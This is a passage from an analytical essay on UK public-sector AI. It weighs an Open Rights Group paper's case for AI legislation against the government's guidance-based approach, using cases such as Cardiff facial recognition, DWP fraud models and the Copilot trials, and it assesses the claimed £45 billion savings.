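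Technology companies broadly supported the government. The committee questioned Ginny Badanes of Microsoft and Rob Sherman of Meta on the same day as Narayan. According to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*, Badanes called the Action Plan "a sensible start" and Sherman said the British approach was in some respects a global model.

A British AI Bill could impose costs on both companies, and Microsoft sells software to much of the public sector. Their praise for the current rules is therefore weak evidence that the rules work.

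Their practical arguments deserve more weight. Badanes said that different rules in different countries could distract companies from the risks those rules were meant to reduce, and both witnesses wanted common international standards. Sherman explained that Meta doesn't build a separate model for each country. A UK-only rule on model design might lead a company to withhold its product, but a rule on how a council uses that model would be much less likely to have that effect.

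Badanes also said people would not use technology they didn't trust, and that strong but proportionate regulation would help earn their trust. That argument holds for a shop or a social network, whose customers can leave, but a benefit claimant can't take her claim to a rival department. A public body can therefore keep using a system she distrusts, and companies have the least commercial reason to protect trust when the state is their customer.

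When the committee asked who should answer for harm, Badanes said accountability belonged "where there's meaningful control", and Sherman expected the courts to look at several parties in any given case. ORG could accept Badanes's principle, but several organisations often share control of a public body's system, and neither witness proposed a legal rule for dividing responsibility among them.

### Guidance or law

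The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Mackenzie-Gray Scott writes that his reforms partly reflect the government's AI Playbook, which the Government Digital Service published in February 2025. Besides human control, its ten principles tell officials to understand what AI can't do, keep it secure, choose the right tool for the job and involve their commercial colleagues from the start. Officials should also have the skills they need, and several other principles come close to ORG's proposals:

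| Playbook principle | Similar ORG proposal | What ORG would add |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI lawfully, ethically and responsibly | Impact assessment | Proof of compliance before launch |
| Manage the whole life of the system | Audits and sunset clauses | Regular tests, and an end date for high-risk systems |
| Be open and collaborative | Incident reporting | A public record of errors |
| Follow your organisation's policies and have the right assurance | Use-case authorisation | Approval for each new use |

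An official who followed the Playbook carefully would already do much of what ORG wants. ORG and the government disagree partly about what should happen to officials who don't follow it carefully.

The government has a respectable reason to prefer guidance to legislation. The Playbook replaced an earlier framework on generative AI after only 13 months, and Parliament rarely rewrites a statute that quickly. A rule written in 2024 about checking a chatbot's drafts would be of little use to an official whose AI agent now completes a whole case. Detailed law could require departments to keep following obsolete instructions.

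Guidance can be revised faster than legislation, which is a reason to keep detailed rules out of law, but not general duties. A duty to publish an assessment before using a high-risk system, for example, would not go out of date when a better model arrived. Parliament could put a few such duties into law and leave the methods to guidance that officials can update.

Ministers could also make parts of the Playbook compulsory for their own departments without an Act, as they did with the algorithmic transparency register and Canada did with its directive on automated decisions. This would be quick and would test their claim that good practice needs no statute. But it would not bind councils or police forces, and ministers could drop the requirement as easily as they introduced it.

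## Do existing laws catch harmful systems?

Narayan's confidence in existing law and Mackenzie-Gray Scott's complaint that hardly anyone checks compliance with it could both be justified for the same system. The test is to ask, for each known British case, who found the fault, how long that took and what happened to the people affected.

### Facial recognition in Cardiff

South Wales Police began using live facial recognition in 2017. Cameras scanned the faces of passers-by, software compared them with a watchlist of several hundred people, and an officer looked at any match before stopping someone. The system deleted faces that didn't match almost at once. Over about 50 deployments, it may have scanned half a million people.

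Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, believed that the cameras had scanned him twice, once on a shopping street before Christmas 2017 and once at a protest the following March. With support from the campaign group Liberty he took the force to court. He lost in the High Court in 2019 and won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020, on three grounds:

- Under human rights law, the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras.
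- Under data protection law, its impact assessment had not dealt properly with the intrusion on people's privacy.
- Under the equality duty, it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software did worse on women or ethnic minorities.

Nobody had proved that the software was biased. The manufacturer would not reveal its training data, for commercial reasons, and the force pointed out that an officer checked every match. The judges held that neither fact excused the force from investigating for itself whether the software was biased.

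This is the best case for the government's position, because three general laws not written for AI applied to a new technology. But the force had been scanning people for three years by then, and the claim depended on a campaigner walking past a camera and recognising what it was. Bridges did not get a ban, either. The court thought using the cameras on those two occasions had been proportionate, and the force resumed using them after rewriting its policies.

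The ruling has not produced common standards elsewhere. Ellen Lefley, a lawyer at the law reform charity JUSTICE, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in December 2025 that the 43 territorial police forces could use AI in 43 different ways. Forces write their own policies on facial recognition, often rely on suppliers' marketing claims about accuracy, and have no central body to test the products on police data. A House of Lords committee made a similar complaint in 2022. According to Legal Futures' *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI*, the committee heard that public bodies often knew little about the systems they were buying because sellers insisted on confidentiality.

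Lefley knew of only one court case about police facial recognition, and blamed the cost and slowness of judicial review. She also described software that police had used for over a year to search stored images for a suspect's face. She said test results released by the Home Office two weeks earlier showed that it was 100 times more inaccurate for black women than for white women. The police don't have to tell people under arrest that this software contributed to the case against them, so those it misidentified have little chance of finding out.

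That same month the Home Office began consulting on a specific legal framework for police facial recognition, which suggests it did not think the existing law was enough.

### A visa tool that no judge ruled on

From 2015 the Home Office used software to rate visa applications green, amber or red. Officials scrutinised the red ones most closely. Nationality affected the rating, and the Home Office kept a secret list of nationalities that counted against an applicant. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, argued that the tool reinforced its own ratings, because closer scrutiny of one nationality led to more refusals, which then became evidence that applicants of that nationality were risky.

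The borders inspectorate described the tool in a public report in 2017 and worried that officials might let the rating decide the case, but the Home Office kept using it for three more years. The charity then applied for judicial review with Foxglove, a group that brings legal cases about technology. In August 2020, shortly before the hearing, the Home Office said it would stop using the tool and redesign it, but did not accept that it had broken the law.

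The Home Office might have won the case, because equality law lets ministers authorise some discrimination by nationality in immigration decisions. The case never reached a hearing, so nobody knows whether that exception would have covered a secret list. To existing law's credit, the threat of a judgment was enough to remove the tool. But it took five years, and the withdrawal did nothing by itself for the people officials had already refused.

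### Fraud models at the Department for Work and Pensions

New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. By 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions was using a machine-learning model to flag possibly fraudulent requests for an official to review. Honest claimants whose requests it flags may wait longer for money they need immediately.

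In February 2024 the department's analysts tested whether the model treated groups differently and found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. They had not tested for race, sex or religion, among other characteristics. The findings became public only in December 2024, after the Public Law Project obtained them through a freedom of information request, and the department blacked out which groups did worse. The department said it had no immediate concerns about discrimination, partly because an official always made the final decision.

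A disparity does not prove that the model is unlawful. The department could defend a disparity by showing that the model was a proportionate way to prevent fraud. It could hardly show that for race or sex without having measured the model's effect on those groups, and the judges in the *Bridges* case refused to accept a human check as a substitute for measuring. But a claimant can't easily bring that argument to court, because she would need to know that the model had flagged her and that her group fared worse.

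A second DWP model flagged housing benefit claims for review. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that it had wrongly flagged 200,000 people. They had to prove their entitlement again, though being flagged did not in itself mean losing money. The model did much worse in general use than in its pilot. In the pilot, 64% of the claims it rated as high-risk turned out to be wrong, compared with little more than a third in general use. Big Brother Watch uncovered these figures too, about three years after the model went into use.

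### Chatbots in police work and asylum decisions

In October 2025 Birmingham's safety advisory group barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa, on advice from West Midlands Police. The force's intelligence report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first told MPs that the force had not used AI. In January 2026 he corrected this in a letter to the Commons Home Affairs Committee, because the false match had come from Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot.

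The chief inspector of constabulary found several other errors in the report, so nobody can be sure that the supporters would have been allowed in if Copilot had got the answer right. The home secretary said she had no confidence in Guildford, who retired within days. This took about three months, much less than the other police and Home Office cases, and no AI law or regulator played any part. The error was also unusually easy to find, because anyone could look up the football results and a parliamentary committee was already asking questions.

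The Open Rights Group has researched the Home Office's use of ChatGPT technology in asylum decisions. One tool summarises an applicant's interview, and another searches the guidance on conditions in the applicant's country. The Home Office removed 9% of the summaries from its pilot of the first tool because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. A caseworker who rereads the whole transcript would notice such faults but would save little time.

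Suppose a software-generated summary of an applicant's interview leaves out a brother's arrest, and the caseworker refuses the claim for lack of detail. The applicant can appeal to a tribunal, which will consider the evidence afresh and may well allow the claim. The appeal would then correct the decision without anyone learning that the software had caused the mistake, and the tool would go on summarising other people's interviews. ORG's work does not establish how often this happens.

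### Two older scandals

Allison Gardner's foreword cites Horizon and the 2020 A-level results. Both cases show what makes a fault easy or hard to discover, but they cannot show that AI creates new dangers because neither involved AI in the modern sense.

The exam regulator, Ofqual, adjusted teachers' predictions using each school's past results, and lowered about 40% of them. Small classes largely kept their teachers' predictions, which favoured private schools. The results came out on 13 August, and the government abandoned them on 17 August. Hundreds of thousands of students had received their results on the same morning, and all of them knew that a formula had set their grades. Ofqual had also published its method.

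The Post Office told many sub-postmasters that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon, and it held the records that could have proved otherwise. It took 555 claimants acting together to expose the defects in court. Lefley concluded from Horizon that criminal courts still don't give the least powerful defendants adequate means to test computer evidence, a lesson that applies directly to AI.

| System | First used | What exposed the fault | What happened | Time taken |
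|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-level formula | 2020 | Students comparing results | Government abandoned the grades | 4 days |
| West Midlands Police's use of Copilot | 2025 | Questions from MPs | Chief constable corrected his evidence | About 3 months |
| DWP model for advances | By 2022 | Freedom of information request | Department kept the model | About 2 years, to disclosure |
| South Wales facial recognition | 2017 | A campaigner's court case | Court of Appeal ruled against the force | 3 years |
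| Home Office visa tool | 2015 | An inspection, then a charity's court case | Home Office withdrew it | 5 years |
| Horizon | 1999 | Sub-postmasters, journalists and a group claim | High Court found defects | 20 years |

The faults that came out quickly were ones that the people affected, or an outsider with ordinary public information, could see. The technology had little to do with why others took longer.

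### How much the public register reveals

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard and its public register should make more faults visible in that way, but public bodies were slow to adopt them. Computer Weekly reports that the register held seven records in March 2024, and that only eight of 32 organisations told the National Audit Office they always or usually complied with the standard. A year later, in *Use of AI in Government*, the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines government spending, criticised the slow progress. It noted that departments had published only 33 records by January 2025 and warned that this lack of transparency threatened public trust.

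Public bodies have published more records since then. The Government Digital Service counted over 70 in May 2025, and *Designing transparency for government AI* reports 125 by April 2026. The AI consultancy Tesseract Academy, which gathered every published record into one collection, found 136 from 73 public bodies. The former Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the DWP had published the most. Ministers have not always had the right number. Murray (2025), in *Public Sector*, told Parliament in November 2025 there were "over 36", about half the total officials had announced six months earlier.

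These totals can't show a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many tools should be on the register. *Government Departments* (Murray, 2026) confirmed that the government has no central tally of the AI tools its departments use. The Government Digital Service overstates the coverage of the records that departments had published by December 2025 when it says they give it a "full picture" of central government services. The exercise covered tools that departments had identified by March 2025. It left out anything introduced later, as well as arm's-length bodies, the agencies that run many services at one remove from ministers. Louise Hooper, a barrister who gave evidence alongside Lefley, said that public bodies were not using the standard properly and that some algorithms were missing.

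The government enforces the standard through its spending controls. A team requesting money for a tool within the standard's scope must first promise to publish a record. This gives officials a strong reason to comply when they buy a new system, but a chatbot included in an office software package may need no separate budget. The requirement does not cover police forces in any case, so West Midlands Police's use of Copilot would not have appeared in the register.

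The content of the records also matters more than their number. The register, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, lists a mortgage calculator and a tool that suggests whether a home suits a heat pump. It also lists software that compares faces when people on probation check in by video, and the DWP's fraud model for Universal Credit advances. Claimants can learn from the register that the fraud model exists, but the disparities were revealed only through a freedom of information request. The register doesn't include error rates by group, which would have made the request unnecessary.

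On 14 July 2026 Emran Mian, the senior official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, replied to the chair of the Public Accounts Committee about the committee's report. His letter, published by UK Parliament, is the most recent official account of progress, but it is about digital skills and gives no figures on the register. Specialists in digital, data and cyber security make up about 5% of the civil service, and the government wants 10% by 2030. Mian admitted that the government had no clear forecast of how many AI specialists it would need. He promised to publish performance data once it was mature and consistent enough.

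The shortage of specialists affects legal compliance as well as the technology. A housing department can't properly consider whether its software disadvantages disabled applicants if none of its staff can test it.

### Where the committee found gaps

The human rights committee concluded that present law does not protect people adequately. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, the committee's report contains 39 conclusions and 20 recommendations for reform. The committee examined the problem from an AI system's design to its daily use.

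Most legal duties start when a system is deployed and fall on its user rather than the company that built it, according to the UK Parliament summary of the report. Regulators have no power to test a system before release or to block the release, and developers cooperate with the AI Security Institute voluntarily. South Wales Police, for example, had to answer in court for possible bias in a product whose maker would not show the force the training data.

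Once a system is running, even people who know it affects them struggle to show that it caused their loss. The committee also doubts that human oversight is much of a safeguard, and says that merely having a person in the process does not amount to meaningful involvement. The DWP relies heavily on having a person in the process when it defends its fraud model.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that it may be unclear who is liable after an AI system goes wrong, and that one fault can affect many people before anyone intervenes. Many regulators oversee AI, but none coordinates their work. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute had told the inquiry that AI is regulated in the UK "only incidentally and not well", Computer Weekly reported.

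Computer Weekly reports that regulators thought the Equality Act already provided most of the framework for dealing with discrimination by AI, but that a lack of resources made most of their enforcement reactive. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, said the government's first step should be to fund existing regulators properly.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to. The Equality Act forbids public bodies from using biased fraud models, and the commission can investigate such models. But if it waits for complaints, it will rarely hear about a model that claimants don't know exists. The committee is more convincing about what happens before release, when regulators lack both the power to block a system and the money to examine it.

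Some of the evidence for gaps in the law is weaker. Hooper told the committee that data protection law does not cover proxies, which are ordinary data that stand in for a sensitive characteristic. A postcode, for example, may indicate a person's likely ethnicity. Carlo gave the example of Durham Constabulary, which used postcodes in a tool that estimated a suspect's risk of reoffending and helped decide between prosecution and a rehabilitation programme. Hooper is right that the stricter rules for sensitive data may not apply to a postcode. However, the Equality Act bans indirect discrimination, which includes applying an apparently neutral rule that puts one ethnic group at a disadvantage without good reason. The suspect therefore has a legal argument, but making it requires statistics about hundreds of other suspects, which the police hold.

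The committee is more convincing when it points out that no UK law bans particular uses of AI, such as guessing a person's emotions. A court could still find that one police force's use of such a tool breached human rights, but only case by case and after the force had already used it on people.

### What people lost in the 2025 reform

Campaigners often cite the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 as proof that protection is getting worse. Hooper reported that many charities thought the Act had "watered down" the safeguards. How much protection a person has lost depends on who makes the decision and how.

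Before February 2026, a council that used software alone to decide who got an emergency grant needed the applicant's explicit consent, a contract that made the automated decision necessary, or a law that required or authorised it. Without one of these, a refused applicant could object that software should not have decided her case, even if the decision was right. Since then, the council has needed only an ordinary lawful basis for using her data, unless the data are sensitive. She keeps the four safeguards for automated decisions but can no longer object to the automation itself, so her protection depends more on her taking action after a refusal.

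This loss is smaller for public services, where Parliament had often already authorised automated decisions. Since 1998, for instance, social security law has allowed a computer to make benefit decisions on an official's behalf. Janis Wong of the Law Society told the committee that organisations no longer need a person's consent and can rely on their own legitimate interests. Public authorities can't use that ground when carrying out their official tasks, so this part of the change matters more to people turned down by a bank or an employer.

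The bigger problem, which predates the Act, is that people have a right to information about an automated decision but no equivalent right when an official takes part, as Lefley reminded the committee. A public body must still describe in general terms how it uses people's data, usually in a privacy notice, but it does not have to tell an applicant that software rated her case.

An officer checked the matches in Cardiff, and officials made the final decisions on visas, benefit advances and asylum claims. Even in 2020, when a formula changed hundreds of thousands of grades, Ofqual argued that no automated decisions had taken place because teachers and exam boards were involved. The old rule would have helped most of these people no more than the new one does. Campaigners want the old rule back, but public bodies could avoid it by having an official approve the result.

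### Which side the cases support

When judges have examined a harmful system, existing law has usually given them grounds to act. They found three breaches in *Bridges*, and the Home Office withdrew its visa tool rather than defend it. None of these cases failed because the harm fell outside the law. Narayan's argument therefore holds up fairly well on the content of the law, except that the law has no controls before a system is released.

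His argument is much weaker on how harmful systems are discovered. A campaigner brought the Cardiff case, a charity brought the visa case, and campaign groups extracted the DWP's figures. Alex Pirlot de Corbion of Privacy International told the committee that her organisation had taken its concerns about algorithms in immigration enforcement to the ICO. People without a charity behind them have to uncover the problem themselves. Carlo described a young woman who needed a liver transplant and learned through her own family's research that a scoring system favoured older patients.

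The cases don't quite fit Mackenzie-Gray Scott's account of deficient scrutiny either. Officials had often found the problem before the campaigners did. The borders inspectorate wrote about the visa tool three years before its withdrawal. The DWP's own analysts measured the disparities in the fraud model, and the Home Office published the facial recognition results that Lefley quoted. But departments had no duty to publish such findings promptly, or to stop using a system until someone had dealt with the problem. A new team of inspectors would add little if departments could respond to its reports as the Home Office did in 2017.

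All of this evidence is unavoidably biased because it includes only cases that somebody discovered. It leaves out any harmful systems that nobody noticed, as well as any that existing law prevented, since a department that drops a bad product after an impact assessment has no reason to announce it. The six well-known cases, two of which aren't about AI, can show how people discover harmful systems but not how often they fail to.

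A random audit could settle much of this. The government would first need a complete list of its AI systems, including those in councils, police forces and arm's-length bodies. Independent auditors would draw 100 systems at random and check each for plain breaches of existing duties. For example, they would check whether the body had carried out the data protection assessment that the law requires, and whether it had tested for the kind of bias that South Wales Police never looked for. These questions have fairly clear answers and don't require a court to rule on each system.

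Suppose there were 1,500 systems. If the auditors found no breaches in their sample, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 45 of the systems (3%) were in breach. If they found ten, the total would probably be around 150, though it could plausibly be anywhere from 75 to 265. With that result, ministers could not dismiss the known cases as isolated failures.

The auditors should also record who, if anyone, had already found each breach, how long the system had been running and whether the people affected had received a new decision. If departments or regulators had already dealt with eight of the ten breaches, the government could fairly say that existing law works, but if they had dealt with only two, ORG would be right that the state leaves most faults for the public to find. Ten breaches would be too few for a precise answer, so the auditors should examine a larger share of the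 systems that affect people's income, liberty or immigration status, and adjust the totals to account for this.

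## Does AI save public money?

Mackenzie-Gray Scott doubts the financial part of the government's case for AI most, warning that the expected savings could turn out to be exaggerated or even fictitious. *A blueprint for modern digital government* (2025), a plan by the former Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), estimates those savings at £45 billion to £87 billion a year, or 4% to 7% of all public spending. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, called the lower figure a "jackpot for the public sector", according to Dunton's *Automating ‘routine tasks’ could save £36bn a year, DSIT minister says* (2025).

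### What the £45 billion covers

Mackenzie-Gray Scott mistakenly presents the whole sum as savings from AI. In DSIT's *State of digital government review* (2025), the study behind the blueprint, officials estimated what the state would gain from "full potential digitisation", of which AI is only a part. A council saves money when residents renew parking permits online instead of by post, for example, even if the website uses no AI.

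DSIT contributed to the confusion, however. Elsewhere in the blueprint, it gave the Incubator for AI, a team that builds AI tools for the civil service, the job of pursuing the same £45 billion.

A minister later split the estimate into three parts in a written answer, DSIT's *Electronic Government* (2025).

| Source of the benefit | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| Automating routine tasks | £36 billion |
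| Moving services online | £4 billion |
| Reducing fraud with digital checks | £6 billion |

The upper figure depends mainly on how much routine work software could automate. Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* reports that Feryal Clark, then minister for AI and digital government, put the upper limit for automation at £72 billion. With the other two parts unchanged, the total is £82 billion. The remaining £5 billion presumably comes from more optimistic assumptions about fraud or online services.

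Officials based these numbers on an earlier analysis of central government, the NHS and the police, which they applied to the whole public sector. This works only if jobs elsewhere are similar. For example, if software could do 30% of the work in a benefits office, where staff spend much of the day on forms, but 10% in a primary school, applying the 30% figure to both would triple the school's estimated savings. The officials also used case studies, which may have corrected for some of these differences.

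The estimate of £45 billion a year is much closer to a ceiling than a forecast. Clark gave no date for achieving it and said it would take substantial investment, which departments had not yet costed. The 2025 Spending Review left it out. When an MP asked why, Darren Jones, then Chief Secretary to the Treasury, replied that it was a "long-term estimate of the potential benefits". He told departments to find savings of at least 5% by 2028-29 instead.

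Laura Gilbert, who used to run the Incubator for AI, told the Commons science and technology committee in March 2025 that the method was "perfectly good" but also "a guess". She expected some easy gains, then a long tail of projects in which 18 months of work might save 1%. Allison Gardner, who later wrote one of the forewords to ORG's paper, was one of the MPs present. The committee's own report, *Rewiring the state*, came out in June 2026. It named hype as one of four barriers to digital government and gave the unsupported £45 billion claims as an example, according to a summary by the website Beyond the Vote. ORG's doubts about the figure are therefore fairly mainstream.

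### Saved time and saved money

An official who saves half an hour a day still draws the same salary. Her department spends less only if it employs fewer people, pays less overtime or avoids hiring. It may instead have her decide more claims, which benefits the public but doesn't reduce spending.

The government has estimated this split for AI in the civil service. Its *Digital and Data Benefits framework* puts the potential benefit at £6.3 billion a year, of which £1.1 billion would be lower costs and £5.2 billion higher productivity. If the same proportions applied to the £36 billion from automation, about £6 billion of it would be cash. This is a rough guide because the split may differ between hospitals and ministries, but ministers have given no firmer figure. In the written answer about the £45 billion, the minister said only that a "sizable proportion" should be cashable.

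Even the £6.3 billion figure is theoretical. Officials produced it by having a large language model read 200,000 civil service job descriptions. A job description lists someone's duties, but not how long they take or how often a file arrives incomplete.

The public sector could save money without AI by replacing digital contractors with permanent staff. DSIT found that a digital contractor costs the public sector £182,000 a year on average, compared with £61,000 for a permanent employee. A department that could recruit its own staff to replace 100 contractors would save about £12 million a year, but half of the government's recruitment campaigns for digital and data jobs failed in 2024.

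The best-known claim of cash saved by AI comes from Hillingdon Council in west London, which uses an automated voice system to answer residents' calls. DSIT credits the system with saving £5 for every £1 spent and providing the capacity of 25 to 30 full-time staff. But DSIT's source appears to be an article in a trade magazine, *The MJ*, titled "PwC and Hillingdon leading the way on AI for residents". An article celebrating a consultancy's work with the council is much weaker evidence than an independent evaluation. Cost per call fell by just 5%, which is hard to reconcile with such a large return unless the system was very cheap or also handled many more calls.

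### What the Copilot trials measured

The government's main trials have tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. In the largest, the Government Digital Service gave it to 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations for the last three months of 2024. Ministers liked the results, which were published in June 2025. Users said they saved 26 minutes a day on average, and 82% did not want to go back to working without it.

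Twenty-six minutes is about 6% of a civil servant's working day. Across 20,000 people, that would equal the work of nearly 1,200 full-time staff. But nobody timed the users, and there was no control group. Users had to estimate how long their work would have taken without Copilot, which is hard even for a recent task.

ORG's paper does not mention this trial. Mackenzie-Gray Scott relies on a smaller one at the Department for Business and Trade, which gave out 1,000 licences over the same three months. About 70% went to volunteers and the rest to staff chosen at random. The evaluators used surveys, diaries and interviews, as in most such studies, but also watched people do the same tasks with and without Copilot.

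| Task | Speed with Copilot | Quality and accuracy with Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a report | Faster | Better |
| Writing an email | Very slightly faster | Better |
| Making slides | About 7 minutes faster | Worse |
| Analysing data in Excel | Slower | Worse |

The observed sessions were small, so the exact differences may not hold elsewhere. But users had recorded in their diaries that Copilot saved them time on data analysis, so the observed result for that task is still a reason to be cautious about surveys. The slides show why speed alone is a poor measure. If a colleague has to spend ten minutes fixing slides that took seven minutes less to make, the department loses three minutes.

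Staff at the Department for Business and Trade didn't use Copilot much either. They averaged 72 actions each over 63 working days, just over one a day. At that rate, a user would have to save about 23 minutes per action to reach the 26 minutes a day in the larger trial. Copilot might save that much time by summarising a long meeting, but not on an email. The larger trial covered many other organisations, whose staff may have used Copilot more.

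According to Mackenzie-Gray Scott, the department found no evidence of improved productivity. The evaluators more cautiously reported no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. Productivity was not a main aim of the evaluation and they had collected little data on it, so the trial neither confirms nor rules out a gain. Some users spent the saved time on more important work, and others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime.

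The Department for Work and Pensions published another evaluation in early 2026, which compared Copilot users with colleagues who had no licence and put the average saving at 19 minutes a day. The comparison group is an improvement, but the evaluation still relied on what staff reported about their own time. The National Audit Office can't yet provide firmer evidence. Its main report on AI in government dates from March 2024, when 37% of the 87 bodies that answered its survey had deployed any AI, usually for one or two purposes.

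Copilot could be worth buying even if all these savings were heavily inflated. Suppose a licence costs £200 a year and an hour of an official's time costs £30. On paper, saving the official just under two minutes a day would cover the licence. Few departments could turn those two minutes into cash savings, but a department could reasonably decide that slightly faster work was worth £200.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

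Mackenzie-Gray Scott also cites a July 2025 study by METR, the non-profit that measures AI time horizons. The study is useful because METR recorded both how fast people worked and how fast they thought they worked.

METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%, but the tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

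The 2025 slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025 and does not describe what AI does for programmers in late 2026. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the original group now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because many participants had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the experiment tended to miss the work where AI helped most. Leading models have improved a great deal since then.

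The Copilot trials are just as old. They tested the product as it was in late 2024, and a newer version might well do better at slides and Excel. A department deciding whether to buy an assistant today therefore has little reason to rely on either the reported saving of 26 minutes a day or the poor results in Excel.

The finding about perception is less likely to become outdated, because it concerns people rather than a particular model. If expert programmers could misjudge their speed by nearly 40 percentage points, civil servants could easily misjudge theirs by six, which would be enough to eliminate the whole saving in the cross-government trial. They could also be underestimating the saving, and the only way to find out is to time the work.

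### When checking takes longer than doing

Mackenzie-Gray Scott's most general argument against the claimed savings is the "verification-value paradox", a term he takes from Joshua Yuvaraj's critique of generative AI in legal practice. AI produces work quickly, but somebody has to check it, and the checking can use up the time saved. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for ten precedents must look up all ten, in case it has invented one.

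How much time AI saves depends on how long its output takes to check. Suppose an official takes 30 minutes to write a letter without AI. With AI, she gets a draft in 5 minutes and then has to check it. She saves 15 minutes if the check takes 10, and nothing if it takes 25.

Errors lower the break-even point. If she has to throw away one draft in five and write the letter herself, she spends an extra 30 minutes on a fifth of the letters, or an average of 6 minutes per letter. To break even, she can then spend no more than 19 minutes checking each draft.

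| Drafts she has to rewrite by hand | Longest check that still breaks even |
|---|---|
| None | 25 minutes |
| 1 in 10 | 22 minutes |
| 1 in 5 | 19 minutes |
| 1 in 2 | 10 minutes |

AI saves time if drafting, checking and correcting take less time on average than doing the task by hand. Small mistakes reduce the saving much less than complete failures do. If the official could repair each bad draft in 5 minutes instead of starting again, one bad draft in five would add only a minute to the average time per task.

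The outcome depends on the task, so "paradox" is too strong a word. Some work is far easier to check than to do. A clerk might need an hour to find the one email in a thousand that mentions a planning objection, but only ten seconds to confirm that the software has found it. Confirming that there is no such email would take her the full hour. Summaries, such as those of asylum interviews, are often hard to check too, because the checker has to read the full transcript to see what they omit.

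Better models reduce the number of drafts an official has to rewrite, but she must still check every draft until she has good evidence that she can safely check fewer. If the supplier proves that the tool gets only one letter in 10,000 wrong, a council could reasonably check a sample of its routine letters. But the law may require an official to consider every case before stopping someone's benefit, and the time that takes limits the saving.

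An official can always make the saving look bigger by checking less. Only glancing at each draft would put a saving of nearly 25 minutes on the time sheet, but mistakes would reach the public. Their cost would appear later in another budget, or would not be recorded at all.

### Costs that appear later

A three-month pilot can easily measure time savings, but the costs of lawsuits, refunds and replacing a failed system usually come later. Mackenzie-Gray Scott is right to include these costs and to say that taxpayers end up paying them, though he gives no figures for any of them.

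The benefit-claims checker shows how much they could matter. With it, the department needed 114 officials instead of 227. If each official costs £50,000 a year, including pension and office space, the checker saves £5.65 million a year in staff costs. That £50,000 is an invented figure, as are the ones that follow. Officials working alone make 2,000 wrong decisions a year, and each costs £1,000 to correct. With the checker, 4,000 wrong decisions a year get past reviewers if they are inattentive, and 1,000 if they are alert.

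| | Inattentive reviewers | Alert reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries saved | £5.65 million | £5.65 million |
| Supplier's fees | −£2 million | −£2 million |
| Assessments and audits | −£0.3 million | −£0.3 million |
| Reserve for replacing the system | −£0.5 million | −£0.5 million |
| Correcting decisions, compared with officials alone | −£2 million | +£1 million |
| **Net saving** | **£0.85 million** | **£3.85 million** |

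The checker saves money either way, but careful reviewing makes it more than four times as valuable. ORG's safeguards cost relatively little in this example. The department could double its spending on assessments and audits and break even if that prevented just 300 wrong decisions.

The table also assumes that every mistake is discovered. If no claimant complained, the department would correct nothing and both columns would show a saving of £2.85 million. The department would have no financial reason to keep its reviewers alert, but claimants would still lose income and spend hours on the telephone. A complete estimate of savings has to include what the public loses, even though those losses never appear in the department's accounts.

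From 2015, the Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to calculate how much welfare claimants had been overpaid. The system spread a person's annual income evenly across the year, so it often produced false debts for people with irregular work. The government expected large savings, but after a legal challenge it had to refund the money and cancel the debts. A royal commission calculated in 2023 that the scheme had cost about A$565 million more than it saved. Robodebt shows how an expected saving can become a loss when the same error affects hundreds of thousands of people, though it isn't evidence that AI is especially risky, because the system used simple arithmetic and not AI.

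Investment is the other large omission from the £45 billion. DSIT found that the public sector spends £26 billion a year on technology, around 30% less than comparable organisations. Closing that gap would cost about £11 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the promised benefit. Spending more would not guarantee success either. In 2023, only 9% of the government's major technology programmes had a "green" rating, meaning they were very likely to deliver what they promised.

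### Who is right about the savings

ORG is right that the £45 billion figure is unproven. Nobody has shown that AI, or digitisation in general, has cut public spending by anything like that much, and the government's own breakdown for the civil service suggests that most of the benefit would not be cash. It is fair to call Kyle's presentation of the number "exaggerated", but less fair to say the same of the officials who calculated it, since they were estimating what might be possible rather than predicting what would happen.

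The evidence does not support the stronger suggestion in ORG's paper that AI often fails to make public bodies more efficient, or even makes them less efficient. Staff in the Department for Business and Trade summarised reports faster and better with Copilot. METR's later work has superseded its study of programmers, which Mackenzie-Gray Scott relies on. His argument about verification is sound, but it is only a reason to avoid using AI for some tasks, and departments have plenty of others.

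Ministers can fairly claim that AI saves time on some office work, and that a licence needs to save very little time to justify its price. But they don't yet know how much time it saves, because most of their figures are users' own estimates. They have even less basis for cutting budgets before the savings appear. A department that must find savings of 5% by 2028-29 may be tempted to cut staff because of survey results. If AI then saves six minutes instead of the reported 26, the remaining staff will have to make up the difference by checking less.

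## Does the state depend too much on a few US suppliers?

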